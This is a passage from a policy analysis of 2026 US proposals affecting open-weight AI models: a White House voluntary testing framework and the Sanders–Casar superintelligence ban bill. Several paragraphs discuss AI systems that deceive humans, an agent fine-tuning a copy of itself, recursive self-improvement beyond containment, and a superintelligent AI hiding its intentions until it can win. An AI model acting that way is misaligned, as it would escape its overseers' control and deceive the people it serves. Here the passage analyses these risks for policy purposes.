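These accounts are compatible. If only the makers of closed American models are asked to submit them, as Ramkumar reports, then the programme leaves out all open models and all Chinese ones. But officials may have decided to protect American open models, while Chinese models merely fall outside a programme meant for American companies. In that case, the exemption gives Moonshot and Americans who use its models no assurance against later restrictions. Administration officials did tell CNN that no executive order banning Chinese models was being prepared.

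The reports also differ on how long the exemption will last. CNN's sources described open models as excluded "at least for now". Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), which draws on the Journal, adds that exempt models might need review later if their capabilities jump. On 12 August, WIRED reported that the White House planned to bring open models into the programme once they reached the frontier. PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) describes this as reversing, or at least softening, what officials had told companies eight days earlier, but if Xinhua's account is right, the White House had planned it from the start.

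The Russian article *Белый дом готовит проверки открытых ИИ-моделей до релиза* (2026) reports that WIRED's sources included a White House representative, who said a frontier model is one at the level of Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. WIRED expected testing to include open models within months. As of early December 2026, the White House does not appear to have published the framework or a revision, and there appears to have been no announcement that testing now includes open models.

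### Which companies the framework covers

| Developer | Models | Reported position in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | Leading closed models; OpenAI and Google also publish weights | Probably covered for their best closed models |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1, closed; Llama, open | Open models exempt; closed ones perhaps below the threshold |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | Grok, closed | Perhaps below the threshold |
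| Nvidia | Nemotron, open | Exempt |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3, open | Not covered |

The framework could come to cover Meta and xAI if they train better models or if the NSA lowers its threshold, which it can do without asking Congress. Ramkumar's sources warned that companies and the White House might disagree about what counts as state of the art.

The exemption seems to apply to models, not companies. If Meta publishes the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 as planned, and both 1.1 and 1.2 exceed the threshold, the government would want to test 1.1 but not 1.2, even though 1.2 would probably be more capable and Meta could not withdraw it. It is less clear what happens when a company sells access to a model for a few weeks before publishing its weights, as Moonshot did with K3. The model is closed at launch, so an American company that did this would probably have to treat it as covered.

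### Why companies found a voluntary test hard to refuse

Industry executives told the Journal that bypassing the review would be risky, especially if someone later raised safety concerns about the model. They had a recent example in the Commerce Department's restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which came ten days after Trump signed the order. The order's clause against licensing did not protect Anthropic, because the department was using export-control law. OpenAI then delayed its latest models while officials completed the framework.

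The White House also made informal requests. In September, the Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with Britain's AI Security Institute until the American government had tested them, according to a Politico report relayed in enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*. The companies had to choose between withholding models from one of the world's best-funded testing bodies and annoying the White House. Anthropic did not give the institute Mythos 5.1, although nothing in the June order required it to comply with the request. The White House later dropped the request, according to a Telegraph report of 11 October that Reuters summarises in The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*.

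The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), calls the order "voluntary in form" but notes that it sets up permanent machinery, including NSA benchmarks and a government-managed review period. A commentary in Homeland Security News Wire, *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, argues that a secret framework could become as prescriptive as a licensing regime, and that outsiders can't tell whether officials approve or reject a model for political reasons. The Center for Democracy & Technology asked the White House to release the document, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor the companies have to disclose the results or who took part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered in September that his company had submitted its Astra model, and he called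 the process "productive".

This pressure would affect open developers differently if the White House extended the programme to them. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* points out that companies the White House had not briefed might struggle to decide whether to opt in. OpenAI and Google have staff in Washington who can find out what officials want. A small laboratory that publishes weights may have no such staff, although the order would let it ask whether its model qualifies.

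### Whether anyone called it a ban

Nobody quoted in the coverage of the August framework calls it a ban on open source. The critics object to its secrecy, its voluntary status, or its exclusion of open models.

The simplest explanation is that a rule that expressly exempts open models gives their supporters nothing to complain about. Supporters might instead judge a proposal by who makes it, and trust a White House advised by David Sacks, a critic of the closed laboratories, more than they trust safety advocates. But in July, when they thought this same administration would restrict open models, they criticised the measures it was said to be considering, both in the industry letter and in Nathan Lambert's remark about dominoes. This suggests that they care more about what a rule covers than about who proposes it.

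WIRED's report allows a rough check of whether the exemption alone had kept supporters of open models quiet, because after 12 August they could no longer count on it. If it had, some of them should then have started to complain, but the two articles that relay the report quote no such complaint. Supporters may trust the White House after all, but it is equally possible that they don't mind a voluntary test. The evidence is also weak because both articles are short. The lack of complaints doesn't distinguish the framework from the bills in Congress either, since no open-model advocate appears to have published the charge against Lieu's bill.

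As reported, the framework isn't a ban in any of the first three senses, because it prohibits nothing and requires nothing of open developers before or after release. Extending it to open models would change little as long as the test stayed voluntary, because a developer could submit a model for testing before publishing it. There might be some chilling effect, since developers can't look up a classified threshold.

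Critics of the FRONTIER Act or the AI Kill Switch Act could reasonably cite the framework as evidence that officials who start with closed models soon turn to open ones, and it supports that objection better than any of the bills do. Within eight days of announcing an exemption for open models, the White House was reportedly planning to narrow it, without a vote in Congress or a public text. However, the plan was to extend a voluntary test, and officials would need some other power, such as export controls, to stop a release because of the result.

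### The models that the test leaves out

The opposite criticism is that the framework exempts the models that most need testing before release, because nobody can recall a model once its weights are published. If the NSA had time to test only one of two equally capable models, it should therefore choose the one whose developer planned to publish the weights. CNN similarly says that the exemption leaves a fast-growing part of the market unmonitored.

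How much this matters today depends on how far open models are behind closed ones. Dahlkamp and colleagues report that open models don't yet match the best American models, and the earlier estimates put the gap at six to twelve months. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, so by those estimates an open model should be about as good as Mythos at hacking between October 2026 and April 2027. It could happen sooner, since Kimi K3 was already very good at coding in July and hacking draws on many of the same skills. Until then, tests of closed models can give the government the early warning that NTIA hoped to get from audits.

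The effect of extending the programme to open models would depend on what "state of the art" means. If the threshold stays at roughly the level of Mythos, as WIRED's account suggests, the programme would cover the first open model to reach that level. If the threshold rises with the best closed model, an open model that is always six months behind will never qualify, even when it is much better at breaking into computers than Mythos was. Including open models would then change almost nothing. The NSA can set the threshold either way, and outsiders would not know which it had chosen.

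The criticism applies mainly to American developers. Moonshot is unlikely to give the NSA an unreleased model, so including Chinese companies in a voluntary programme would probably reveal little about their models. The government can also test an open model without its developer's help. It could have used K3 as a paying customer at launch, and run the weights on its own computers once Moonshot published them. Such tests come too late to delay a release, but hospitals and banks can still use the results to decide which weaknesses to repair first. With Nvidia or Meta, however, the exemption means the government loses as much as 30 days of warning that the company might have been willing to provide.

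Another complaint is that the framework burdens closed laboratories but not their open competitors. If a closed laboratory leads the open ones by six to twelve months, a 30-day wait uses up between a twelfth and a sixth of that lead. The 90 days in the May draft would have used up between a quarter and a half. These are upper limits, because a company can let the government test a model while the company finishes its own checks.

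Five Democratic senators made a version of this complaint in a letter to Trump on the day of the meeting. They objected that the best American models faced "opaque, case-by-case restrictions" while Chinese alternatives seemed cheaper and more predictable. They asked him to work with Congress on a law that, in Reuters' summary, would make testing permanent for the most advanced American-made models. Permanent isn't quite the same as mandatory, but a law would at least make the rules public. It could also cover American open models but would not cover Chinese ones, so American companies would still face a test that Moonshot did not. Amodei had more reason to be disappointed, because he wants mandatory tests for both open and closed models. The Straits Times calls the exemption a setback for him.

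### The administration's reasons

The White House has not publicly explained the exemption, and it did not answer CNN's request for comment. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, came closest to explaining it at a security conference in Las Vegas. He said the administration wanted to support American open-source AI, which had a "tremendous role", and that a regulatory regime would be "obsolete 48 hours after" officials finished it. The second remark supports making tests voluntary and flexible, but it applies just as much to closed models, so it can't justify treating open ones differently.

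The first remark comes closer to an explanation. The administration wants American companies to offer open models that can compete with Chinese ones, and making only American developers wait for a review would make that harder. Nvidia adds a security argument. Announcing its Open Secure AI Alliance in July, it said the choice was between building defences on "a few opaque systems" and building them on open tools that any defender can study. That is a good reason to let companies publish open models, but it doesn't explain why the government should not review them first.

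The exemption also seems inconsistent with the order's fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which says the administration is "not in the business of picking winners and losers". Under the framework, the administration asks three companies to submit their best products but exempts some of their competitors because they release their models with open weights. If officials chose the three companies for making the most capable models, as they could argue, a capability threshold would have been enough, and the exemption would have been unnecessary.

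The next decision may come from the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump created on 4 October under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that the task force has 120 days, until 1 February 2027, to recommend how the government should oversee AI, and that it is considering mandatory incident reports. Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race* reports Clayton as saying that open-source models, once released, can serve good or "nefarious" purposes. He has not said whether he would test them before release.

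## The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act and calls to stop frontier development

On 23 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department has written safety rules. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the House version the next day. Unlike the White House framework, which tests finished models, the bill would stop developers from training new ones. Its sponsors say it would apply to every advanced system, and its threshold is low enough to cover a model whose weights Meta published in 2024.

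Governments can stop frontier development without banning open-weight models, as a LessWrong post argued in November, but the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would ban them.

### What the bill would prohibit

The bill would permanently ban anyone from developing or deploying artificial superintelligence. *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the sponsors' press release as reprinted by the Orlando Advocate, defines this as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance "across most domains", or that could destroy or disempower humanity.

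The pause would apply to less capable systems. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House bill generally defines an advanced AI system as one trained with at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the California and New York laws. The secretary of the new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust this threshold every year. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), after the pause companies would have to submit a plan before developing a system and get final approval before deploying it publicly. The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, or modify their own functions.

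| Rule | What it would forbid or require | Effect on open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Pause, until the department is fully staffed and has made its rules | No training, modifying or fine-tuning of systems above the threshold, and no deployment of unreleased ones | No new releases above the threshold, and no fine-tuning of published models above it |
| Approval, after the pause | A plan before development and approval before public deployment | Release only if the department agrees |
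| Permanent ban | No superintelligence, and no systems with precursor characteristics | No release of such a model |

The penalties are much heavier than those in the other safety bills. People who recklessly break certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and others could be banned from the AI industry for ten years. Companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, means being forced to dissolve and permanently stop doing business.

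Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, but it was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. After Democrats won both chambers in November, Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, one of the original sponsors, called for the party to put the pause and the ban at the top of its agenda on "day 1". The sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill if Congress doesn't pass it by January.

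### Which open models the pause would cover

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar from early September, does not mention open weights, and neither does their press release. Both describe rules for "any person or entity". If the bill contains no separate provision for open models, whether the rules apply to a model depends on how much compute went into it.

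Llama 3.1 405B is clearly above the threshold, since Meta reported using 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train it. DeepSeek V3 is below it, at an estimated 3.3 × 10^24. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) lists newer models among the most capable open ones, including GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8. By the usual formula, K3 would exceed the threshold if it used 100 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token and trained on about 17 trillion tokens. That isn't many more than the 14.8 trillion DeepSeek used for V3 in 2024, so K3 may well be above the threshold, but its size alone isn't enough to confirm this.

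The threshold would also cover developers well behind the frontier. Performing 10^25 operations would cost about $10 million on the hypothetical chip used earlier, or about $30 million at the efficiency DeepSeek reported for V3. An open laboratory that could not afford a $100 million training run could still cross the threshold.

Under the reported terms of the pause, people could still download and run a model above the threshold if its developer had already published it. But nobody could fine-tune it, even to improve its Welsh. That is a literal ban on one of the main uses of open weights for as long as the pause lasts. The same rule would bind closed developers and, read literally, would even stop OpenAI from fine-tuning one of its own covered models to correct a fault. But a closed model has only one developer that would have to comply, whereas thousands of people fine-tune open models.

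Some users of open models would not know they were breaking the law. Developers often don't publish their training compute, so a start-up that fine-tunes K3 might have to guess whether the pause applies. Recklessness in criminal law usually means ignoring a known risk, so a user who was unaware of the risk would have some protection. A company whose lawyer has warned that the model is probably above the threshold would have less. The department could help by publishing a list of covered open models.

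If "deploy" includes publishing weights, as it does in the state laws, the bill would literally ban the release of new models above the threshold during the pause, both open and closed. After the pause, releases would depend on the department's approval. Like MacCarthy's proposal in Tech Policy Press, the bill would keep models that fail their review off the market. Officials could reasonably demand more of an open model because they could never withdraw their approval in practice.

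The yearly adjustment could also bring smaller open models under the bill without a vote in Congress, if it allows the secretary to lower the threshold. Under the FRONTIER Act, thresholds can only rise, but The Standard reports no such rule for this bill.

### "Can easily be modified to exhibit"

The sponsors' early summary defined superintelligence more broadly than their later press release. It included any system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" capabilities that match or exceed those of humans across a broad range of domains or tasks. The press release doesn't mention modification and covers only systems that exceed human performance. The shorter wording may be a real change or only a paraphrase. Either way, any law that limits capability needs to address systems that could easily be modified to exceed the limit.

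The phrase makes a system's legality depend on what someone could soon turn it into. Otherwise, a company could finish all but one small step of a superintelligent system, such as connecting it to the tools and memory it needs for long tasks, and claim that the unfinished system was legal.

The developer of a closed model largely controls how it is modified, whereas the developer of an open model has to consider every modification anyone might make, including by methods not yet invented. Suppose a laboratory publishes a model that is legal in 2027, and in 2028 somebody discovers an inexpensive technique that makes it much more capable. A closed developer could take the same model offline, but the department, which is responsible for supervising the destruction of superintelligence, would have no realistic way to do so for open copies on private machines.

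How much this would restrict open releases depends on the word "easily". Removing a model's refusals is easy, but it only reveals abilities the model already had. Nobody has turned an ordinary model into a superintelligent one with an afternoon of fine-tuning. If "easily" means with little money and known methods, most open models could probably pass. If it includes whatever a rich company might manage in the future, a cautious developer would have to stay far below the limit or keep its weights private. A closed competitor with an equally capable model could go closer to the limit.

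The ban on precursor characteristics raises a similar difficulty. Almost any language model can write a convincing lie when asked, so "the capacity to deceive humans" needs a much narrower definition before it can distinguish one model from another. The criterion covering a system's capacity to modify its own functions may apply to open models more often than to closed ones. An AI agent running an open model on a computer that holds the weights could, if capable enough, start a program to fine-tune a copy of itself. An agent that uses a closed model through an API has no access to the weights. Openness could therefore give a system the forbidden capacity even if the two models were otherwise identical.

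### The case for stopping the frontier and leaving open weights alone

danielms (2026), in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, argues that the greatest danger is recursive self-improvement. This is the process in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, until one of them is too powerful for anyone to contain. The remedy in the post is to stop frontier development, which danielms calls "a very specific ask" that does not require banning open-weight models, AI in general or data centres. Since companies won't regulate themselves, the government has to force them, and the post points to the Sanders–Casar bill as the means.

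According to danielms, current open models are not intelligent enough to improve themselves and can't work for long enough at a stretch. Laboratories behind the frontier also couldn't use them to do so, because AI research and training need enormous amounts of computing power. danielms also argues that the models frontier companies use internally are far better at AI research than open ones, by a margin that is probably growing. If these claims are right, a government could deal with the immediate danger by stopping the few companies with the best models and the most chips.

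Scott Alexander supports the point about compute in Astral Codex Ten. In 2016, he was among those who objected to OpenAI's original plan to be open. People thought then that AI might consist of clever algorithms, in which case anyone who had one could have become a frontier laboratory. As it turned out, he writes, people can use an open model but not improve on it.

The post opens with a disclaimer that danielms works at a company that serves open-weight models. Such a company would benefit if the government stopped the closed laboratories and left open models on the market. Readers therefore have reason to check the post's premises, and they can do so without trusting danielms.

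The claim about compute is the strongest of them, but it applies better to small laboratories than to large companies. A cloud company or government with hundreds of thousands of chips and no good model of its own could download an open-weight model and build on it, which would save it the work of developing a first one. A pause would therefore have to cover anyone with enough chips, not only the current leaders.

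The claim about capability will not stay true for long, and sources disagree about whether the gap is narrowing or widening. Hedlin writes that it is narrowing, and cites an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that leading open models are four to seven months behind in cyber capabilities. This may be compatible with danielms's account, which compares open models with the systems that companies keep for their own researchers, while the institute measures hacking. Open models could catch up at hacking while falling further behind at AI research.

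Other critics would disagree about which danger is the main one. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, an essay that does not respond to danielms, treats open models themselves as a near-term risk. It argues that trained-in safeguards offer little or no protection in open models, and that many of their developers never included significant ones. Stopping frontier development would not protect a hospital from an attack that uses a model already on the internet. danielms could accept all of this, since the title claims only that open models are not the *immediate* problem. But anyone who thinks a man-made epidemic is a more urgent danger than self-improving AI will order the priorities differently.

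The weakest part of the post is its choice of bill. The post calls for a stop to frontier development, but the Sanders–Casar pause would apply from 10^25 operations, a threshold Meta's open model exceeded in 2024. It would forbid people to fine-tune models that danielms considers harmless in this respect. A bill that fitted the argument would set a much higher threshold or cover only companies with very large amounts of computing power.

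### Slowing down by opening up

Jake Gold, who builds AI infrastructure, thinks openness could slow frontier development. On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to pace its progress. Gold (2026) replied the same day in *An open letter to Dario* that Amodei should ask for a different law, one requiring companies to publish the weights of any model they offer to the public. Under that law, Anthropic would have had to release Fable's weights on the day the model launched.

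A company that has to give away each model can earn less from it, so it has less reason to spend billions on the next. Dean Ball appears to have feared the same effect from open weights in general. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) disputes this, arguing that if customers value the best models, they will keep paying for them and free substitutes will pose little threat. That is a good reply as long as the free models are worse. Under Gold's law, the best public model would itself be free to copy, and its developer would have to compete on price with every cloud company.

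Gold's proposal would do little about the danger that worries danielms, because it exempts models that a company uses internally or for research. A laboratory could keep its best system private and use it to develop a successor. The law would also make it permanently impossible to withdraw any dangerous ability of a public model. But the proposal shows that someone can want both slower progress and open weights.

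### Where safety organisations stand

In August Alexander tried to find out who was leading the campaign against open weights, but nobody admitted to it. Some supporters of open weights suspected people who worry about AI causing human extinction, a group that he says includes him. He calls the suspicion "a reasonable inference", because nobody can keep an open model permanently aligned.

He reports that most AI safety organisations have nonetheless stayed quietly neutral, and he knows of none that makes open weights a main focus of its activism. He doesn't name the few groups whose policies would harm open weights as a side effect, and he admits that he may not be fully up to date, so his account is an informed participant's impression rather than a survey. One exception was the Center for AI Policy, which in 2023 openly wanted to stop open developers from advancing the frontier.

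Alexander is neutral for reasons of political timing. He thinks people hate preparing for disasters and overreact once one has happened, so campaigners should use their influence only on dangers that give no useful warning. He argues that a superintelligent AI would hide its intentions until it could win, so waiting for evidence would be fatal. But criminals who use open models to hack would cause visible damage first, and then "everyone will panic and ban open-weights AI". He expects roughly the same of bioterrorism, since AI should make attacks twice as deadly before it makes them a thousand times as deadly.

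He acknowledges that this might fail for biology, because attacks are so rare and AI is improving so fast that there may be no small attack to serve as a warning. He doesn't discuss the further problem that a ban passed after the first disaster could not recall the open model that caused it.

Open-weight advocates may not find this kind of neutrality reassuring. Alexander doesn't want to campaign for a ban, but he thinks open weights probably won't last. He also wants safety advocates to support policies that are good for other reasons even if they damage open models, and to admit the damage. By that standard, supporters of the Sanders–Casar bill should acknowledge that its pause would stop people from fine-tuning some open models.

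Safety groups also disagree about the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, credited Sanders and Casar with taking superintelligence seriously, but wanted "a more measured approach" and did not endorse the ban.

### When a ceiling becomes a rule about release

A ceiling limits how powerful a model anyone may build, while a release rule limits what a developer may do with a model it has built. An open developer can obey a ceiling and still publish everything it makes, so a ceiling alone is not a ban on open weights.

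The bill would direct the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence. Suppose that under one such agreement, every country forbade training any model with more than 10^25 operations in total, including any later fine-tuning, and did not restrict publishing weights. A laboratory could publish a model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations, but anyone who fine-tuned it with more than another 10^24 would break the agreement. Fine-tuning with 10^24 operations would cost about $1 million on the hypothetical chip, or $3 million at DeepSeek's efficiency.

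The laboratory could go on publishing if the agreement held only the stranger responsible. If the laboratory were also responsible for what others did with its weights, the ceiling would in effect restrict the release of models near it. The laboratory could leave a margin by publishing only models well below the ceiling. A stranger who started from a model trained with 10^24 operations would still have to do nine-tenths of the computation needed to reach 10^25, so publishing that model would hardly help anyone break the agreement. Publishing one trained with 9 × 10^24 would save a violator nine-tenths of the computation. A sensible agreement might therefore restrict the release of weights only when a model is close to the ceiling.

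If the ceiling were set at the level closed models had already reached, it would at first affect only closed developers. It would affect open developers once their models caught up. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese laboratories, which make most of the leading open models, are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow the Americans' methods and learn from their models. So if American companies stopped tomorrow, open models might reach the same level within about six to 14 months. This is a rough inference, because Chinese laboratories might slow down for lack of chips, or speed up because the models they were copying were no longer improving.

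A ceiling on training would apply equally to open and closed developers. Once open developers reached it, they could keep publishing models at the permitted level but could not train beyond it. People who think open models should always be free to improve would be right to call that a loss.

The ceiling becomes harder to enforce once people can cheaply modify published weights to exceed it. As long as this takes a large data centre, governments can enforce the limit by watching data centres, so danielms's argument relies heavily on the claim about compute. But if better methods halved the necessary compute every year, a modification that costs $1 million to $3 million today would cost about $30,000 to $100,000 in five years, and inspectors could not watch every computer capable of it. Governments would then have to accept that some people would exceed the ceiling, or stop developers from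 publishing the models that made it easy. Stopping publication would be a literal ban on releasing those weights, even if nobody had intended one when they agreed on the ceiling.

If a limit on capability counted the capabilities a model could easily gain, as the sponsors' early summary did, it would reach this point sooner than a limit on compute. Each cheap new method of improving models would then lower the capability level at which a developer could safely publish a model, while a closed developer could respond by changing its service.

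### Who called these proposals a ban on open source

None of the news reports on the Sanders–Casar bill quotes anyone calling it a ban on open source. The Standard mentions critics who fear that slower development would make the United States less competitive, and Roll Call reports objections to a U.S. pause without an international agreement. The silence about open models may be partly because the bill is unlikely to pass. It may also be because the bill threatens OpenAI with dissolution, so it doesn't look like a way to protect the company from competition, as critics usually suspected of the other safety bills.

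On the day Casar introduced his bill, the programmer Xe Iaso published a complaint of this kind, but about Anthropic. *Anthropic posted cringe on main* (Iaso, 2026), drafted in late July, responds to Amodei's statement on open weights and its call for mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models. Iaso argues that advocating "what amounts to a ban" is advocating a ban. As the words "amounts to" indicate, this is a claim about a de facto ban, and the principle is sound. But Amodei's testing proposal isn't a de facto ban on open models in general, for the reason given earlier. Iaso's complaint would fit the Sanders–Casar bill better, since a pause on deployment would stop a covered open release whether or not the model was dangerous.

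The charge that safety advocates want to ban open source is much older than the bill. In *Sometimes people say releasing model weights is bad*, an earlier discussion on LessWrong, one commenter reported regularly encountering the impression that people who work on AI safety greatly fear the release of current models. The commenter thought this impression was false and kept people from looking into the subject. Another commenter spelled out the slogan behind it, that alignment research is foolish "because you want to ban open source AI". Used this way, the phrase is a claim about what a group of people want, so it can't be confirmed or refuted by reading a bill.
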